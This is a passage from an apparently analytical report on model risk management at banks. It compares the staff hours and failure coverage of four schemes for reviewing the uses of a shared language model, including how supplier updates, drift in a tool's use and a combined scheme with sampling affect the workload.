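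The figures cast doubt on the stronger claim that examinations can make up for what banks don't record. To check whether the marketing assistant still writes only marketing, an examiner has to read what it has written. About half of the banks in the study have logs that they don't routinely read but could produce for an examiner, and a third keep none. At the banks without logs, the examiner would have to rely on the owner's description of the tool, which the bank also relied on when it set the grade.

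An examination can also come too early to catch a problem. Within six months, the marketing assistant's grade was too low for how it was being used, but an examination shortly before that would have found nothing wrong. Examiners could address this under their existing powers by asking for a list of the uses regraded since their last visit. If a bank has 50 uses of a language model and hasn't regraded any of them in a year, either those uses have changed very little or the bank hasn't been checking them.

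## The review schemes compared on one example bank

Checking for drift takes staff time, and the people who do it usually have reviews to write as well. A bank choosing a scheme therefore needs to know roughly how many hours each one would take and which failures it would catch. The example bank has 40 low-tier, eight medium-tier and two high-tier uses of one language model, and could choose among four schemes.

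### How long a review takes

Every figure in this table is an assumption:

| | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a use on its own | 10 hours | 120 hours | 400 hours |
| Review of a use that builds on a review of the model | 5 hours | 60 hours | 250 hours |

A review of the shared model takes 600 hours, which is also an assumption. (Earlier examples used a flat 300 hours for any full validation. The 400 hours here allows for the extra work on uses as serious as credit memos and payments.)

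There don't appear to be any published figures to check these against. In a survey of banks by ProSight (2026), about three in four fully validate their top-tier models at least every two years. Cost was the most common barrier to doing more, at 69%, but the published results don't include what a validation costs or how long it takes. Oliver Wyman (2025) describes a roundtable of ten banks and building societies where heads of model risk called validating AI outputs resource-intensive and reported hiring significantly more staff to meet UK expectations, but it gives no figures. The Prudential Regulation Authority set those expectations, and the cost-benefit analysis in its *CP6/22* (2022) accepts that banks would face one-off and continuing costs but doesn't estimate either.

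The figure of ten hours for a low-tier use may be too high. About 30% of institutions in ProSight's survey never validate their lowest-risk models, and 60% never validate AI that they class as a tool rather than a model.

### What each scheme costs

| Scheme | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Grade and review each use separately | 40 × 10 + 8 × 120 + 2 × 400 | 2,160 |
| Hold every use to the highest tier | 50 × 400 | 20,000 |
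| Review the model and leave the use reviews unchanged | 600 + 2,160 | 2,760 |
| Two-layer review | 600 + 40 × 5 + 8 × 60 + 2 × 250 | 1,780 |

Reviewing every use to the standard of the highest tier would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 people working for a year, and 16,000 of those hours would go to low-tier uses. The workload would also encourage teams to avoid calling their tools models. Participants in the Oliver Wyman roundtable were already debating the incentives to classify or declassify models to keep the work manageable.

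Two-layer review takes the fewest hours of the four schemes, 380 fewer than grading by use. Its 50 use reviews take 1,180 hours instead of 2,160, so it takes less time than grading by use only if the review of the model takes under 980 hours. The eight medium-tier uses account for 480 of the 980 hours saved on use reviews.

The result is fairly sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Grading by use | Two-layer review | Effect of choosing two layers |
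|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,160 | 1,780 | Saves 380 hours |
| The shared review shortens each use review by only a quarter | 2,160 | 2,220 | Adds 60 |
| The bank doesn't review low-tier uses at all | 1,760 | 1,580 | Saves 180 |
| Automation shortens use reviews by 40% but not the model review | 1,296 | 1,308 | Adds 12 |
| The number of uses in each tier grows by half | 3,240 | 2,370 | Saves 870 |
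| The 50 uses split into 17 low, 17 medium and 16 high | 8,610 | 5,705 | Saves 2,905 |

The second row is the most worrying for supporters of two-layer review. On these figures, a shared review has to shorten the use reviews by about 28% on average to save as much work as it adds, and nobody has published evidence of how much work it saves.

The 40% figure for automation is the midpoint of McKinsey's estimate that automation could cut validation time by 30–50%. That row probably makes two-layer review look worse than it should, because automation would help most where a shared team runs the same tests on every version.

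Two layers of review suit a growing inventory because each extra use takes less work to review. In Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, all the surveyed banks reported having more models than two years earlier, and 17% of investment banks reported increases of more than half.

The even split in the last row comes from a survey of 100 risk leaders by RMA, a banking industry association, in which models divided almost equally among high, moderate and low risk. The example bank has a far larger share of low-tier uses. That seems right for a language model that anyone on the staff can use, but a bank that used one mainly for lending and compliance would have a mix closer to the survey's and would save much more.

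Reviewing the model and leaving the use reviews unchanged could be worth the money, even though it takes 600 more hours than grading by use and repeats many tests. At the $100 an hour used earlier, the model review costs $60,000. Suppose a defect that made both high-tier uses fail would cost $20 million, and the review halved its yearly chance. If half of each use's 2% risk came from the shared model, the review would cut that chance from 1% to 0.5%, saving an average of $100,000 a year. If only a tenth of the risk did, which is more plausible for wrong answers, the review would save $20,000 a year and take three years to pay for itself.

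The repeated tests also have some value as a second opinion. The comparison of hours is fair only if a 250-hour review of the credit memo tool, together with the shared review, is as good as a 400-hour review of the tool alone. It is not as good if the other 150 hours would have been spent reading loan files.

### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose the supplier releases a new version and the bank rechecks only its two high-tier uses. If the bank grades by use and redoes both reviews in full, the work takes 2 × 400 = 800 hours. Under two-layer review, the shared team spends 150 hours retesting the model and the owners spend 100 hours on each use, for a total of 350 hours. These figures are assumptions too.

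Each update therefore saves 450 hours, more than the 380 saved on the first round of reviews. With one update in the first year, two-layer review still takes fewer total hours as long as the original model review takes under 1,430 hours (980 + 450). With four updates, the limit is 2,780 hours.

A bank that grades by use might not redo everything. If each owner could recheck a high-tier use in 175 hours, the two schemes would take the same total time. But the owners would have to decide what to retest without anyone having checked how the new version differs from the old one.

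*Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason based on a paper by the Alan Turing Institute and others, recommends treating changes to a tool's instructions, document stores and software connections as model changes when they could materially alter its behavior. If the example bank's owners each rewrote their instructions once a month, the bank would have 600 changes a year to sort through. Most would affect a single use, so under two-layer review the owner could retest that use and leave the shared findings unchanged.

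### Which failures each scheme would catch

The next table compares the four schemes on the five ways the example bank could misjudge its risk. "Would catch" means someone has the job of looking in the right place, but could still miss the problem.

| Failure route | Grading each use | Highest tier for every use | Model review, use reviews unchanged | Two-layer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defect in several uses | Might: one reviewer may find it, but other owners may not hear | Might: reviewers probably find it, but nobody has to connect 50 reports | Would catch: a team tests the model for all uses | Would catch: published conditions also tell owners what to fix |
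| Small losses that arrive together | Would miss: the bank compares each loss with the threshold separately | Might: nobody adds up the losses, but full reviews make them rarer | Would miss: reviewers look for defects, not totals | Would miss: linked entries show the sharing, but nobody adds up the losses |
| Low-tier output in a high-tier decision | Might: the credit memo reviewer may ask where the text comes from | Might: a full review may show that the meeting tool omits remarks | Might: either the model review or the credit memo review may reveal it | Might: reviewers may trace the text, but pasting leaves no link |
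| Uses that outgrow their grade | Would miss: the grade describes the use on the day of the review | Might: the tool had a full review, but for its old task | Would miss: neither review looks for later changes | Would miss: an approved tool keeps working on a new task |
| Shared tools, memory and access | Might: reviewers may check permissions, but not notes left by other agents | Might: reviewers check every agent, but one at a time | Might: the model review doesn't cover accounts or memory | Might: only if the shared review extends to accounts and memory |

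The most expensive scheme wouldn't reliably catch any of the five failures. Its reviewers would study each use for 400 hours, but most of the failures depend on connections between uses or on changes after the review.

Two-layer review handles shared defects better than grading by use does, but it handles drift in a tool's use no better. The marketing assistant's reviewer approved it after spending five hours on promotional emails, but a manager started using it for debt letters. Six months after the approval, the tool still runs on an approved version of the model through an approved key, and neither review requires anyone to look at it again. The bank also needs triggers for regrading a tool when its use changes.

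The missing sum is easier to overlook because the example bank's model is already in the high tier, so the $2 million that the bank could lose if all 40 low-tier uses failed together doesn't raise the tier further. But that possible loss should affect what the shared team tests. A team that thought only about credit memos and payments might concentrate on financial figures and instructions hidden in documents, and spend little time on the routine summaries and drafts that most of the 40 uses produce.

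### The combined scheme

The example bank can fill these gaps in two-layer review by adding a total-reliance check, regrading triggers, and a review of shared accounts, document stores and memories.

Each use keeps its own tier. McKinsey recommends this because a single tier for the model may understate the risk of its most serious uses. An agent's tier also depends on what its account allows it to do. Under the approach in iason's summary, highly autonomous agents would be in a higher tier by default.

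The bank then gives the model the higher of the tiers set by the highest-use and total-reliance rules. It recalculates total reliance whenever it adds a use that could change the tier. Shared accounts and memories get tiers in the same way, so the account that can release payments goes in the high tier even if most of the agents using it only look things up.

The reviews then follow the two-layer procedure. After that, the bank relies on regrading triggers and random samples of requests from the low-tier uses to notice drift.

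The first-year cost, with the last three figures in the table also assumed, would be:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Review of the language model | 600 |
| Reviews of the 50 uses | 1,180 |
| Review of shared accounts, document stores and memories | 100 |
| Total-reliance check | 20 |
| Reading 50 requests a month from each low-tier use | 400 |
| Total | 2,300 |

The combined scheme takes 2,300 hours, 140 more than grading by use. But grading by use doesn't include any sampling, which would raise its total to 2,560 hours. Even without sampling, grading by use takes longer if there is one supplier update in the year, at 2,960 hours compared with 2,650 for the combined scheme.

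The bank could save most of the sampling time by accepting slower detection. If reviewers read ten requests a month from each low-tier use instead of 50, sampling would take 80 hours a year and the whole scheme 1,980. They would have a 91% chance of noticing within a year that 2% of a tool's requests had become high-stakes (1 − 0.98¹²⁰), whereas the larger sample gives a 95% chance within three months. A year may be acceptable for a tool that customers never see, but it would be much too long for one that writes to people about their debts.

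Each addition has some support in SR 26-2's advice on aggregate risk, changes in materiality and new uses, though that guidance excludes generative AI. The Federal Reserve text also suggests that internal auditors generally judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous, without repeating the validators' work. In the combined scheme, auditors could test the triggers, for instance by asking a colleague in another department to start using the marketing assistant and checking whether anyone regrades it.

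Many banks would have to build parts of this first. According to WatersTechnology, a third of banks keep no logs for generative AI, so they have nothing to sample. Of the European banks in McKinsey's survey, 25% had a dedicated team for validating generative and agentic AI, and only 4% had built dedicated tools for it.

The combined scheme still doesn't reliably catch the haulage company's missing warning. Reading 50 of the meeting tool's requests might show that it leaves out remarks, but not that a colleague pasted its notes into a credit memo. The best place to look is the credit memo itself. Tracing the sources of 20 finished memos, at three hours each, would take 60 of the credit memo review's 250 hours. Reviewers would learn whether loan officers often rely on meeting notes, but they could easily miss a practice that only one or two officers follow.

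### When a simpler scheme is enough

A bank with few uses can grade each one separately. On the assumed figures, a shared review saves 150 hours on each high-tier use, 60 on each medium-tier use and five on each low-tier use. Recovering the 600 hours the shared review takes would require four high-tier uses, ten medium-tier uses or 120 low-tier uses. A bank with one high-tier use, one medium-tier use and three low-tier uses would spend 550 hours on separate reviews and 925 on two layers. The shared review would probably be shorter at such a bank, with less to cover, but it would have to take under 225 hours to save any time.

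Grouping similar uses may be enough for a bank in between. Participants in the Oliver Wyman roundtable recommended it over running many separate AI projects. If the example bank's eight medium-tier uses formed four similar pairs, and the second review in each pair took half as long, the eight would take 720 hours instead of 960. The 240 hours saved are half of what two-layer review saves on these uses, but grouping doesn't require a separate review of the model.

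If one high-tier use dominates, the bank can test the model as part of reviewing that use. For a bank with a credit memo tool and 49 low-tier uses, separate reviews take 890 hours and two-layer review takes 1,095. The credit memo reviewers will already have learned how the model handles figures and long documents, and they can send those findings to the owners of the other 49 uses in an afternoon. The bank should still add up the possible losses from the low-tier uses, which at $50,000 each could total $2.45 million.

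A bank whose agents have no power to act can skip much of the review of shared accounts, because a fraudster who plants false account details has to get them past an employee before any money moves. The bank still needs to check who can read the documents and whether one tool's notes reach another, since a person may also act on a false note. Many banks may still be in this position, since only 11% of respondents in ProSight's survey, run before April 2026, said their institutions were using agentic AI. A bank that relies on this exception should review its shared accounts before it gives any agent permission to make payments or change records.
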